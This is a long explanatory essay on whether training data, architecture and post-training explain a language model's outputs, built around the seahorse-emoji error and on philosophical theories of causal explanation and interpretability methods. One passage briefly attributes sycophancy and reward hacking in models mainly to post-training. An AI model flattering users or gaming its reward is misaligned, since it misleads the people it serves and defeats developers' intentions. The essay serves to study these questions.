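# Whether Training Data and Architecture Explain What an AI Model Does

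## What is upstream of a model's behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers design a training process that sets the billions of numbers on which its replies depend, but no programmer writes the rules for choosing its words. Developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. So when a model does something unexpected, people tend to explain it by the model's training text, its design, or the score that training pushed it to improve. Whether such statements explain anything is partly a question about AI and partly an old question in the philosophy of science, where philosophers still don't agree on what an explanation must contain.

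The seahorse emoji is a small example from 2025. There isn't one; a formal proposal for it failed in 2018. Yet GPT-5, then the model behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude told users that it existed, and the replies came apart at the point where the symbol should have appeared. Theia Vogel, whose blog post duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes, offered the natural first guess: many of the people whose writing went into the training data think there is such an emoji. (Plenty of people do. Vogel also brings in the Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share, according to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*.)

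If the guess is right, someone who says "it was in the training data" is saying something true and naming a cause that a developer could do something about. But the same explanation applies to nearly everything a language model gets right. The octopus emoji, which does exist, was in the training data too. The explanation also doesn't show how old forum posts lead to a particular reply today. The dispute is about whether those gaps matter, and for which questions.

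### From design to output

A language model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple units, loosely called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights. The architecture determines how many layers the network has, how they connect and what operation each performs. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. The transformer's distinctive operation is attention, which lets the model draw on the most relevant parts of a text when it processes any one part. Before training, the weights are typically random, so the network's output is noise.

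Networks work on numbers, so a separate component, the tokeniser, cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each one with a number. Developers choose where to cut. *Motif 3* (2026), for instance, describes a tokeniser whose tokens can each span several words, so that the model needs fewer tokens for the same text.

Developers also choose an objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. At first, the objective is almost always to predict the next token. Given "I like my coffee with cream and", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training compares that distribution with the token that came next. Trott's *How a model got its weights* defines the usual measure of error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is about 0.7 if "sugar" had a probability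 of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it had a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats the process on more text.

Pretraining repeats this exercise on an enormous scale. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI for which they released every stage, including the data. The main run used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next 100 billion were selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, were used to extend the length of text it could handle. The corpus for *Motif 3* was about twice as large, at roughly 12.5 trillion tokens. What a model learns from its data changes as training goes on. In experiments by Tyler Chang and co-authors that Trott recounts, the predictions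 of small models first resembled word frequencies, then the statistics of word pairs, then those of longer and longer sequences.

A pretrained model continues text, which doesn't always answer a question well. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues first trained the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers to imitate example responses, then to favour the better of two responses. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a numerical reward for each. For example, a correct solution to a mathematics problem gets a high reward and a wrong one gets a low reward. Training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

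"Training data" can mean several different things, and "training" also covers influences that are hardly data at all. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (earning reward in a way the developers did not intend) mainly to post-training rather than to the web text used earlier. The stages also overlap. The 100-billion-token portion of Olmo 3's training, for example, already contained instructions and worked reasoning, which the developers included to prepare the model for later stages.

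A model's weights normally stay fixed after training ends. A document from the pretraining corpus, or a reward from the last week of post-training, can therefore affect a reply only through the changes it made to the weights, unless the same document also appears in the prompt. Data, objective and reward are upstream causes because they shaped the weights before the finished model ran. The choice of architecture and tokeniser is also upstream, but both continue to operate in every conversation.

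The prompt is the text that the model receives, and with it the mechanism starts to run. The tokeniser cuts the prompt up, and the network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, its activations. The weights are the same for every user. The activations are different for every prompt. In a transformer they have a convenient structure, because each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the total after *n* layers as

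final state = starting state + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where each *a* is the contribution of a layer's attention and each *m* that of its multi-layer perceptron, a block that transforms the information at one position without looking at the others. The sum makes it possible to ask what any single part contributed. It does not make the parts independent, since each computes its contribution from what the earlier ones have already written.

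The last step compares the final state with a stored pattern for each token and turns the matches into probabilities. The program picks one token, often with an element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next. Brian Huang's account in *Is there a seahorse emoji?* offers a second explanation for the seahorse error. He proposes that the network builds up a state meaning roughly "seahorse" plus "emoji", just as it would for any other animal. For most animals a token matches that state, but none does for the seahorse, so the program picks another token and produces the wrong symbol. This explanation concerns the computation from prompt to output rather than what people wrote on forums.

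### One reply, one model, many models

The thing to be explained (the explanandum) can be a single output, a persistent tendency of one model, or a pattern that many models share. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes sorting explanations of machine learning by what they explain and what they use to explain it. One kind uses the trained model to explain a single prediction, without reference to training. Another uses the model and its training procedure to explain its whole profile of inputs and outputs. A third concerns an entire class of models, for example why large neural networks perform so well on data they were not trained on.

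Vogel's guess explains some of these better than others. Models from different companies made the same mistake, and a popular false memory, spread across the sort of public text that all these companies collect, is a good candidate for a common cause. It is a better one than any quirk of a single company's methods. The guess is still useful for explaining the standing tendency of one model, but there are other possible explanations. Vogel also suggested that so many sea creatures have emojis that a seahorse is a reasonable extrapolation, for people and models alike. heise remarked on how readily ChatGPT goes after a definite answer when it could admit ignorance, and a habit like that might well come from post-training. The guess doesn't explain why a particular reply contained one wrong symbol and not another, because the forum posts were the same for every conversation while the replies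 varied. Huang's account, together with the wording of the prompt and random sampling, explains that better.

A better-controlled experiment that Trott describes supports the same point. Fehlauer and colleagues studied sets of models that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The models' predictions began close to uniform, became sharply more alike, drifted apart, and then slowly converged again, with the larger models converging more. The shared data, along with the shared architecture, may help explain why the models came to resemble one another, but the data cannot explain why two of them differed.

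Biderman and colleagues (2026) grant in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that explaining a particular output is useful, but they consider "why did the model develop this behavior?" a more scientific question. They reason that an account of the training process applies to any model the process produces, not just to one set of weights. This is a fair argument about tendencies and patterns, but it is less help to a person who wants to know why they received one harmful answer or were refused one loan. Räz observes that the full history of an output, with all its data and every step of training, is too large for anyone to grasp, so it would not work as an explanation even if someone wrote it down.

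### Looking inside

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability starts with the network's internals and works towards its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues describe one main approach as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

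The parts are rarely single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the space of activations, often a direction, that corresponds to a concept and influences how the model behaves with respect to it. The word can also mean the thing in the world that the structure represents, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping the two meanings apart in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. A circuit is a set of features, or of larger components such as attention heads (the units that carry out attention), together with the connections that carry information between them.

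To test a hypothesis about part of a model, researchers change that part and watch the output. They may switch it off (ablation), overwrite its activations with those from another run (patching), or push the activations along a chosen direction (steering). Trott and a collaborator used ablation to study how models settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In a very small model, they found attention heads that linked "lamb" to the word before it, and the link strengthened during training just as the model got better at telling the meanings apart. Because two things can grow together without either depending on the other, they then disabled the heads. Performance fell by more than when they disabled heads at random, but early in training, before the model had the ability, disabling them made no difference. The ability did not vanish, and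 other heads did some of the same work, especially in larger models.

Saying that a head mediates a behaviour, or that a feature controls it, is a causal claim even if it doesn't use the word, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their example is refusal. If a model's activations at some layer predict whether it will refuse a request, that layer contains information about refusal, but it may not cause the refusal, because something earlier in the network might produce both. Altering the activations and finding that refusals become more or less frequent is better evidence, but it concerns an average over the prompts tested. It doesn't show what would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered, and Joshi and colleagues think researchers mostly can't yet verify answers to such questions. The distinction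 between a tendency and a single output also applies to research on circuits, where some studies look for the components that sustain an ability across a set of prompts and others trace the computation behind one answer.

Training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would differ if given examples had been missing from its training or had counted for more. Barez and colleagues do not class it as mechanistic, because it attributes behaviour to the data and ignores the computation in between. They still cover it because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic methods, using internal analysis to suggest where a behaviour came from and then searching the data to check.

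### Three things to ask of an explanation

How much the remark about the training data explains depends on the standard for an explanation. The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. By this modest standard, the remark counts as an explanation if it is true, though it may not be very informative.

One can also require an explanation to identify what made the difference. The false claims about the emoji meet this requirement only if the model would have answered differently without them, with everything else the same. They may not meet it, because if the model is extrapolating from the sea creatures that do have emojis, as Vogel also suggests, a developer could delete every mention of a seahorse emoji from the data and get the same reply.

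One can instead require an explanation to describe the mechanism, meaning the parts and operations that turn the prompt into the answer. Huang's account attempts this. Even if every step of it were correct, it could still leave open why the network came to answer "yes". Conversely, a developer could retrain the model without the false claims, see the error disappear, and not know what had changed inside it.

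## Explanation as information about causes

In *Causal Explanation* (1986), Lewis proposed the easiest of these standards to meet: "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". How demanding this standard is depends on what a causal history contains and what counts as information about it.

### A crash and its causes

Lewis uses a car crash as an example. The road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. If any one of these had been absent, the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Each had its own causes, which were also causes of the crash, and so on back in time. These causal chains share links. For example, whatever in childhood made the driver reckless led to both the drinking and the neglected tyre. There are also more links between any two in a chain. The corner and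 the oncoming car caused a swerve, the swerve on ice caused a skid, and then the driver braked, which made matters worse.

One event causally depends on another, separate event if, without the second, the first would not have happened or would have been far less likely. The causal history of an event is the smallest collection that contains the event, its parts, and everything on which any member of the collection depends. The causal history of the crash includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother.

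Lewis thinks people who name different things as "the cause" of a crash could all accept the same causal history. One may blame the tyre, another the alcohol, and a third the driver's upbringing. They differ over which part of that history matters for their inquiry. One may be looking for whatever is easiest to fix, while another is looking for someone to blame.

People arguing about why an AI model did something often cite different causes of the same output. When ChatGPT said there was a seahorse emoji, its reply depended on pretraining, on the post-training that made the model answer questions, on the user's wording and perhaps on random sampling. An engineer who blames old forum posts and a colleague who blames rewards for confident answers may both be right. But they may also disagree about whether the reply depended on the forum posts at all, which only an investigation of the model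 or its data could settle.

### What counts as information

Naming a cause is the simplest way to give information about a causal history. A speaker can also name several causes that acted at about the same time, or trace a chain of causes. For the seahorse error, a chain might run from people's posts to the developer's collection of text, then to the weights, the activations and the reply.

Often a speaker can't identify a particular cause and can only say that there was one of a certain kind. Lewis still counts this as explanatory information. Most talk about training data is like this. Someone who attributes the error to false claims on the web usually has no single post in mind, and means that its causal history includes some posts of that sort.

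A speaker can be vaguer still and describe only the overall pattern, for example that the process was biological and not merely chemical, or that it was a case of resonance. Lewis reads "We have lungs because they keep us alive" this way. It conveys that lungs came from whatever process produces life-sustaining organs, and leaves open whether that process was evolution or creation. Vogel's suggestion that the model extrapolated from other sea creatures similarly describes a familiar kind of process, generalising from similar cases, without giving the steps.

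Information about causes can also be negative. If someone asks why a CIA man was there when a foreign dignitary dropped dead, the answer that it was a coincidence rules out a plot, at least in the recent part of the causal history. A developer who reports that nobody wrote a rule about seahorses likewise rules out one way the error could have happened. Lewis finds a little information even in the old joke in which a doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue.

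These examples all concern single events, but the thesis extends to kinds of event. To explain a kind of event is to give information about what the causal histories of its members have in common. Struck matches light because friction makes small hot spots, a compound in the match head gives off oxygen, and the oxygen feeds the flame. Lewis expects the final parts of these histories to be the most alike, however much the earlier parts differ. The common features needn't be present in every case. Meteorologists know much about what commonly happens in storms, though they have no law for what every storm of a certain type will do.

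A language model's replies, right or wrong, share an early history because they all depend on the same training. Under Lewis's definition, a statement about that training still counts as general information about the errors, but it does not explain why the model made errors rather than giving correct answers.

### Seven ways to explain badly

Lewis lists seven ways an act of explaining can be unsatisfactory, but he declines to say how much information, or of what quality, counts as an explanation. His list is useful for assessing the common remark "the model did it because it was trained on internet text".

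1. The information may be false. This remark rarely is, because today's large language models do learn from web text. But listeners may take it to mean that the behaviour itself was there in the web text, and that can easily be wrong, as it would be for sycophancy if that comes mainly from post-training.

2. The information may be true but slight, or may leave open possibilities that are too unlike one another. This is the remark's worst failing. The model might have absorbed a false claim, or it might have extrapolated from true ones. It might also have picked up a confident tone from people who never mentioned the subject. The remark is compatible with all of these, and a developer would have to deal with each of them differently.

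3. The speaker may be right by luck. Anyone can make this remark about almost any behaviour without having looked at a single training document.

4. The information may be stale news. It is to most people who know what a language model is, though not to someone who thought that programmers wrote the replies.

5. It may be the wrong sort of information. A person harmed by one reply wants to know about that reply. An engineer wants to know what to change. Neither asked what all of the model's replies have in common.

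6. The listener may be unable to take it in, or may not believe it. Here the remark does well, since it is short and easy to accept. Handing someone the whole training corpus would convey vastly more, and nobody could use it.

7. The speaker may fail to correct a mistake that the listener already holds. Suppose that a user imagines a chatbot looking up its answers in a stored copy of the web. The remark does nothing to dislodge that idea and may well reinforce it.

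Lewis points out that someone describing Melbourne's rail and tram network could go wrong in the same seven ways as someone explaining an event, and he concludes, "There is no special subject: pragmatics of explanation." (Pragmatics is the study of how context and purpose affect communication.) He also rejects some other demands that philosophers have made, such as that a good explanation should show that the event was to be expected. It should show this only if it is true. If a program happens to draw a token that had one chance in a thousand, a good explanation of the reply will show how unlikely it was.

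### Railton's ideal text

The leading theory when Lewis wrote was Carl Hempel's covering-law model, which held that a complete explanation is ideally a valid argument from true laws and true particular facts to the conclusion that the event took place. Hempel compared a causal remark that leaves the laws and conditions vague to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis replies that explanation "is something we may have more or less of". He compares it to treasure that a shipwreck has scattered over the sea floor. Nobody will find all of it, but each coin is worth having and is a clue to where others may be.

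Peter Railton reached a similar position in *Probability, explanation, and information* (1981) while keeping Hempel's covering-law arguments. As Lewis describes the proposal, every event has an enormous "ideal text" that would explain it in full. The text consists of these arguments, fitted together like the proofs in a mathematics book, so that the conclusion of one is a premise of another. For a chance event, the argument establishes only how probable the event was, and a note adds that it happened. The argument might establish, for example, that a radon-222 atom had a 50% chance of decaying within 3.825 days, and the note would add that it did. Nobody writes out the whole text, so real explanations are fragments of it or hints about what it contains.

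Lewis sees little left to dispute with Railton, although he takes the vast structure to consist of events and Railton takes it to consist of arguments. They still disagree about whether information about laws is itself explanatory, but Lewis doubts that anyone could settle this, because in practice nobody learns about causes without learning about laws. The ideal text also appealed to philosophers who worried that talk of context would make explanation subjective, because people's interests determine which fragment of the text they want but don't alter the text itself. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, recount Wesley Salmon's complaint that purely pragmatic theories have no place for objective relations of relevance, and his suggestion that Railton's ideas could help to supply them.

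A language model is an unusual test case because we can obtain the last part of the ideal text. If the weights are public, anyone can take them together with the prompt and the random numbers used in sampling, follow the program's arithmetic, and derive the reply. This derivation comes close to what Hempel asked for, but it would run to billions of numbers, and a person who read them all would probably still not know why the model affirmed the emoji. Lewis warned of a similar problem. A complete covering-law argument presents one cross-section of the causal history, and it may include a lot that the listener takes for granted and nothing new about what they want to know.

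Adding causal detail does not always improve an explanation. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* keeps the requirement that explanations give causal information but rejects the idea that they get better in proportion to how much they give. One of his examples, borrowed from Larry Wright, is a house fire that began when a candle fell on a curtain. Suppose the candle had fallen before, and the owners had therefore treated the curtain with fire retardant. The helpful explanation is then that a recent cleaning wore the retardant off, and a detailed history of the candle's fall might be less informative.

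Another of Pendergraft's examples, taken from Elliott Sober, is a population with two types of organism in which natural selection favours whichever type is in the minority. The mix settles at the same proportion from almost any starting point. This explains the proportion without specifying where the population started or how it got there. Sober concluded that such explanations aren't causal, but Pendergraft thinks they give a less direct kind of causal information. An error that models from several companies share might have an explanation like this. If almost any large collection of public text would produce the error, from almost any starting weights, then the details of one company's training run would add little to an explanation of why the models share it.

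### Whether almost anything counts

A view this generous invites the complaint that it lets nearly any remark pass as an explanation. Skow, in *Causal explanation*, an encyclopedia article, compares it with two stricter theories. On the simplest theory, "E happened because Q" is a causal explanation if and only if Q identifies at least one cause of E. Lewis asks for less. "Some people from Massachusetts" is a partial answer to "Who came to the party?" even though it names no guest, and a partial answer to a why-question needn't name a cause. It only has to exclude something. Take a complete hypothesis about the causes of E to be a statement of the form

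C₁, C₂, … were causes of E, and nothing else was.

Then Q gives information about the causes of E if and only if Q rules out at least one complete hypothesis. James Woodward's manipulationist theory requires more than either, because an explanation must identify factors that would have affected the event if they had been different and show how the event depends on them.

Skow raises problems for both Lewis's and Woodward's theories. If someone breaks a window with a baseball bat, "the window broke because there are no ghosts" seems false, yet it passes Lewis's test because it rules out every hypothesis on which a ghost was among the causes. A defender of Lewis can answer that the remark is true but pointless, since everyone knows there are no ghosts, and that people mistake its pointlessness for falsehood. This answer works less well for radioactive decay. If a radium atom decays without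 any cause, "it decayed because its decay was uncaused" passes Lewis's test and may be surprising news, but it still doesn't sound like an explanation. Woodward's theory seems too strict in a different case. Suppose the person with the bat secretly had confederates ready to break the window in the same way at the same moment. "Because I hit it with a bat" still explains the breakage, although the window would have broken just the same without the swing.

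Sober pressed the complaint against Lewis with the example of a flagpole. From the length of its shadow at nine in the morning, we learn that whatever caused the pole's height produced a pole able to cast that shadow. On Lewis's view, the shadow would therefore help to explain the height, which is absurd. Skow replies in an earlier paper, *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?*, that this fact does not count because it does not narrow down the possible causes. A better example involves three boys near a broken window. Learning that Dewey did not throw the rock, and that one of the other two did, narrows down the possible causes without naming one. In that paper Skow defended an extended version of Lewis's view, but he has since moved towards the simple theory and defended something like it in a 2016 book.

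Turning the knob on a stove halfway brings a pan of water to 80 degrees, so the position of the knob explains the temperature. A person who also knows what temperature every other position would produce understands more, and Skow counts that further knowledge as explanatory too. This extension matters for claims about training, because someone who says that a model learned from internet text has identified a cause of its behavior but has said almost nothing about how it would behave if trained on different data.

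Adopting a stricter theory, however, would not rule out the remark about internet text as an explanation. The remark names a cause, so it satisfies the simple theory. It also goes a small way towards satisfying Woodward's, because it implies that the reply would have been different without the training. The theories disagree about ghosts and coincidences, but the remark is weak for other reasons: it gives little information, the information is already familiar, and it is often irrelevant to the question. That is a good reason to follow Lewis in asking how good an explanation is before asking whether it counts as one.

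A drawback of Lewis's view is that saying something has been "explained" is no longer much praise. A company could truthfully say it had explained a harmful reply while telling the public almost nothing. A critic who accepts Lewis's view can't object that the company gave no explanation, and has to say what the explanation leaves out.

### A listener with something to decide

If quality is what matters, it would help to have a measure of it. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, propose one. A "because" statement is true, on their account, only if it cites an actual cause, meaning something that contributed to the outcome. How good it is depends on the listener:

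goodness = expected reward after hearing the explanation − expected reward without it

The reward stands for how well the listener does at whatever they have to decide.

In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, a neighbor whose roof is also thatched, wonders whether to replace it. He doesn't know whether the fire depended on the thatch alone, the drought alone, both together or either one, and he considers all four equally likely. In fact, the fire required both. Replacing the roof has a payoff of 0. Leaving it has a payoff of −1 if thatch is a cause of such fires and +1 if it isn't. Alice can truthfully say "because of the thatch" or "because of the drought". Each answer eliminates one of the four possibilities, so the two are equally informative.

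Citing the thatch is more useful to Bob than citing the drought. The account assumes that people tend to choose the better option but don't always do so, and a parameter sets how strong that tendency is. With the parameter at 1, the formula gives Bob a 62% chance of making the right decision, which is to replace the roof, before Alice speaks. If he takes her words literally, the chance rises to 73% when she cites the thatch and falls to 58% when she cites the drought, so a true statement about causes can leave a listener slightly less likely to choose well than if he had heard nothing.

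Usually a speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide. For such cases, Harding and colleagues imagine a game in which the listener picks a factor to change and is scored by how often changing it would change the outcome. On this account, an explanation is good if it points the listener to a factor that would make a difference in many circumstances.

The account also complicates the objection that citing a known cause tells the listener nothing new. In another example, Bob knows that his lateness annoyed Charlie but worries that he is also in trouble for forgetting Charlie's birthday. When Alice says "because you were late", Bob already knows about that cause, but he learns that the birthday didn't matter, because Alice would have mentioned it if it had. Similarly, a listener who hears "It was just the training data" may infer that nothing was wrong with the rewards or the instructions,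 though the speaker may have no evidence for that.

The communication-first account is fairly close to Lewis's. He had already counted it a defect to give people information they don't want. Harding and colleagues agree that explanations are like other acts of communication apart from their causal content, and they use the listener's needs to judge how good an explanation is, not whether it is one. They are stricter than Lewis about the word "because", since "just a coincidence" cites no actual cause. They disagree with him more deeply about how much work remains after saying that explaining is a way of informing. Lewis thinks the rest belongs to the general study of communication, and he lists his seven defects without ranking them. Harding and colleagues think philosophers need a detailed theory of the exchange between speaker and listener, and they try to derive the familiar virtues of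 explanations from their one measure.

Harding and colleagues apply this account of explanation to an example from Norwood Russell Hanson. A physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake, and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen took this to show that explanations have no common core. Harding and colleagues answer that all four speakers cite parts of one causal structure, and that the best part to cite depends on who is listening and what they have to do. By that measure, "it was trained on internet text" has some value for a person who thought experts had written the chatbot's answers and was about to rely on one, but none for an engineer who already knows it and must choose between changing the data and changing the reward.

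## Enabling conditions, triggers and historical causes

In Hanson's example, four speakers each cite a different cause of a road death, and none of them mentions gravity. People routinely sort the factors behind an event into causes and mere conditions, usually without argument. When someone strikes a match and it lights, we call the striking the cause and the oxygen a condition, although the match needed both to light. If a model's architecture or training is only a condition of an odd reply, citing it may be about as helpful as citing oxygen to explain why the match lit.

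### Mackie's INUS condition

In the classic analysis, *Causes and Conditions*, J. L. Mackie (1965) examines what experts mean when they say an electrical short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good automatic sprinkler in the right spot.

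Mackie's answer is that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that were jointly enough. Let A be the short-circuit, B the presence of flammable material and C the presence of the sprinkler. A, B and the absence of C together suffice for a fire, and A is not idle, because the other two would not have started one by themselves. Other sets would also have sufficed, such as one containing the overturned stove. In full,

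fire if and only if (A and B and not-C) or (D and E and F) or …

The short-circuit is thus an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Mackie called such a part an INUS condition, after the initials. In general, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. To say that A caused P on a particular occasion is usually also to imply that A and X were present and that none of the alternatives in Y was. Fire investigators argue this way when they trace a fire back to the short-circuit and rule out the stove.

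They can do so without being able to list everything in X or Y. Mackie compares this to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who. Similarly, a researcher might have good evidence that some documents contributed to an AI's behaviour and still be unable to say what else was needed to produce it.

The seahorse error fits the pattern. Let A be a user's question about the emoji, B a set of weights that favours "yes", and C a search tool that would have corrected the model. The alternatives in Y would include a user who tells the model to pretend that the emoji exists. The question and the weights are then both INUS conditions of the false reply, so the formula doesn't distinguish between them. It doesn't distinguish the match from the oxygen either. Every set of conditions sufficient for an ordinary fire includes oxygen, and Mackie still counts such a factor as an INUS condition.

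Whether a factor counts as a cause or a background condition depends on the causal field, the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean "Why did he develop it now and not earlier in his life?", and a dose of radiation may be the answer. It may also mean "Why did he develop it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not?" Radiation can't be the answer then, because every man in the field was exposed to it. Mackie thinks it is generally arbitrary whether we treat a given feature as part of the field or as a possible cause, but we can't treat it as both at once. Likewise, a model's training is part of the field when a user compares two of the model's replies, but it is a possible cause when an engineer compares the model with another company's.

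Two of Mackie's harder cases have counterparts in training. In the first, Smith and Jones commit a crime, and if they had not, the head of their organisation would have sent other members to do it. Mackie holds that Smith and Jones still caused the crime. Similarly, a collection of web pages may have caused a model's error even if the developers would otherwise have used a different collection containing the same false claims. In the second case, lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp drops a lit cigarette in the same place. Neither event passes Mackie's test, which he accepts because most people would hesitate to call either one the cause. The false posts about the emoji and the many real sea-creature emojis might each have been enough to produce the error. If so, this standard doesn't settle whether either one caused it, although the error required at least one of them.

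A known weakness of the analysis is that, like other theories that define causes by sufficient conditions and laws, it can wrongly count one effect of a common cause as the cause of another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001). If the same posts led a model both to affirm the emoji and to describe its colour, the first tendency might be part of a sufficient condition for the second without producing it. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, keeps the INUS pattern but assumes that basic physical causal connections already exist, and uses the pattern to explain what we mean when we make causal claims about them.

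### What counts as normal

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a condition is normal in its context and a cause is a departure from what is normal. What counts as normal depends partly on where the event occurs. Oxygen is a mere condition of a forest fire, but it may be a cause of a fire in a laboratory that deliberately excludes it. It also depends on the inquiry. An Indian farmer may blame a famine on drought, while the World Food Authority blames the government for not building up reserves and treats the drought as a condition.

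By this test, the transformer architecture is usually a condition of what a language model does, because most leading models have it. It becomes a candidate cause when an engineer compares a transformer with a network of another design. False claims in the training data can also be either a condition or a cause. A member of the public may be surprised that a company trained its product on false claims, and call them the cause. An engineer knows that any huge collection of web text contains such claims, and may instead blame the failure to filter them or to test the finished model.

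Contrasts explain how people choose among causes better than general principles of conversation do. The farmer compares the famine with an ordinary year, in which the government keeps no reserves and nobody starves, and so cites the drought. The official compares it with a country that stores food against drought, and so cites the lack of reserves. Lewis came close to saying that the distinction between causes and enabling conditions lies entirely in our interests. He wrote that calling the availability of petrol a cause of the car crash would be strange in any ordinary context, though not false, and he left the choice among causes mainly to the general principles of conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that such principles are too general to explain how people pick out causes in particular.

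The distinction therefore depends partly on which comparison interests people and partly on fact, since they can be wrong about what makes the difference in the comparison they choose. The choice can also reflect a judgement about how people ought to behave. The official's idea of what is normal, for example, is partly an idea of what governments should do. A company that names web text as the cause of a harmful reply, and treats its own filtering as background, has made a similar judgement about what the public may expect of it.

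### Skow's background conditions

Skow (2018), in *Causation, Explanation, and the Metaphysics of Aspect*, thinks that causes and background conditions differ in kind, because causes are events and background conditions are states. He therefore rejects the idea that conditions are just causes we are ignoring. He tells the two apart with a test from linguistics. "One thing Jones did was break the window" is good English and "One thing Jones did was be tall" is not, so only breaking the window counts as doing something. An event happens when something does something. Striking a match passes the test, but a room doesn't do anything by containing oxygen.

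Most of the countless states in the room have nothing to do with the match, so Skow needs a way to tell which states are background conditions to a given event. He uses a distinction between two levels of reasons from his earlier book, *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation* (2017). A first-level reason is a reason why something happened. A second-level reason is a reason why some other fact is a reason why it happened. For example, Jill throws a rock at a window, Joan catches it in her mitt, and the window stays whole. Joan's catch is a first-level reason why the window stayed whole. Jill's throw is a second-level reason, because it is a reason why the catch mattered, but it would be absurd to say that the window stayed whole because Jill threw a rock at it.

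Laws of nature work in the same way, according to Skow. A rock dropped from 1 metre lands at about 4.4 metres per second. The height of the drop is a reason why it lands at that speed, and the law relating speed to height,

speed = √(2 × height × gravitational acceleration),

is a reason why the height is a reason. A background condition is then a state that is a reason why the cause had its effect. Oxygen is a reason why striking the match lit it. In 2017 Skow still thought that oxygen was also a reason why the match lit. A year later he dropped this, arguing that nothing can be a reason why an event happened unless it caused the event or, in a different kind of case, constituted it, as the faster motion of molecules constitutes a rise in temperature. States can't cause anything, so oxygen is only a second-level reason.

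People do seem to cite conditions when someone asks why an event happened. In one example, Jones strikes a match and it throws off sparks instead of lighting. Smith asks why it sparkled, and Jones says that it is coated with a certain compound. The coating is a state, yet this is clearly a good answer. Skow replies that Smith saw Jones strike the match and doesn't need to hear about that. She is really asking why the match sparkled *as a result of being struck*, and the coating answers that question.

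Much depends on whether states can be causes, and Skow and Lewis disagree about this. Lewis used "event" broadly enough to cover the presence of copper in a sample, so he had no reason to exclude the presence of oxygen as a cause. Ordinary speech often supports him, since people readily say that an icy road or a bald tyre caused a crash. Skow has to say instead that the ice was a reason why the swerve ended in a crash. He supports this with a theory that the most basic causal statements have the form "X caused Y to do something by doing something". Readers who reject that theory can also reject his view that the presence of oxygen is not a cause. His distinction between levels does not depend on the theory, and it is more useful than that view for thinking about models.

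Many statements about a model's architecture describe states, such as the network having a certain number of layers or its vocabulary having no token for a seahorse emoji. On Skow's account, neither state is a cause of any reply, though each may be a reason why a prompt led to the reply it did. Other statements about architecture describe events, such as a tokeniser cutting a word in two or a developer deciding to adopt that tokeniser, and both of these can be causes. "It's the architecture" can refer to either a state or an event.

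A background condition may still be what the listener wants to know. In Huang's account of the seahorse error, the missing token is a background condition, like the coating on the match, but it is also the most illuminating part. The user already knows that they asked a question, and is puzzled that it led to a picture of some other animal.

### Triggers and structures

Fred Dretske drew a related distinction in the 1980s, best known through his example of a thermostat. When the room cools, a strip made of two metals bends and closes a circuit, which turns on the furnace. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that makes the process start when it does. The structuring cause is whatever made the system such that a fall in temperature turns on the furnace and does nothing else. Dretske used the term both for the wiring and for the earlier events that produced it, such as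 an electrician's visit.

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the contrast with a friend's garage door that a thermostat opens as the day gets warmer. Someone could describe every physical step from the bending strip to the motor, and a visitor would still want to know why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. An open door may cool the house or let the dog out in warm weather, or it may have been a joke. Any such answer is very different from a description of the circuit. In Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the computer's hardware and programming are structuring causes.

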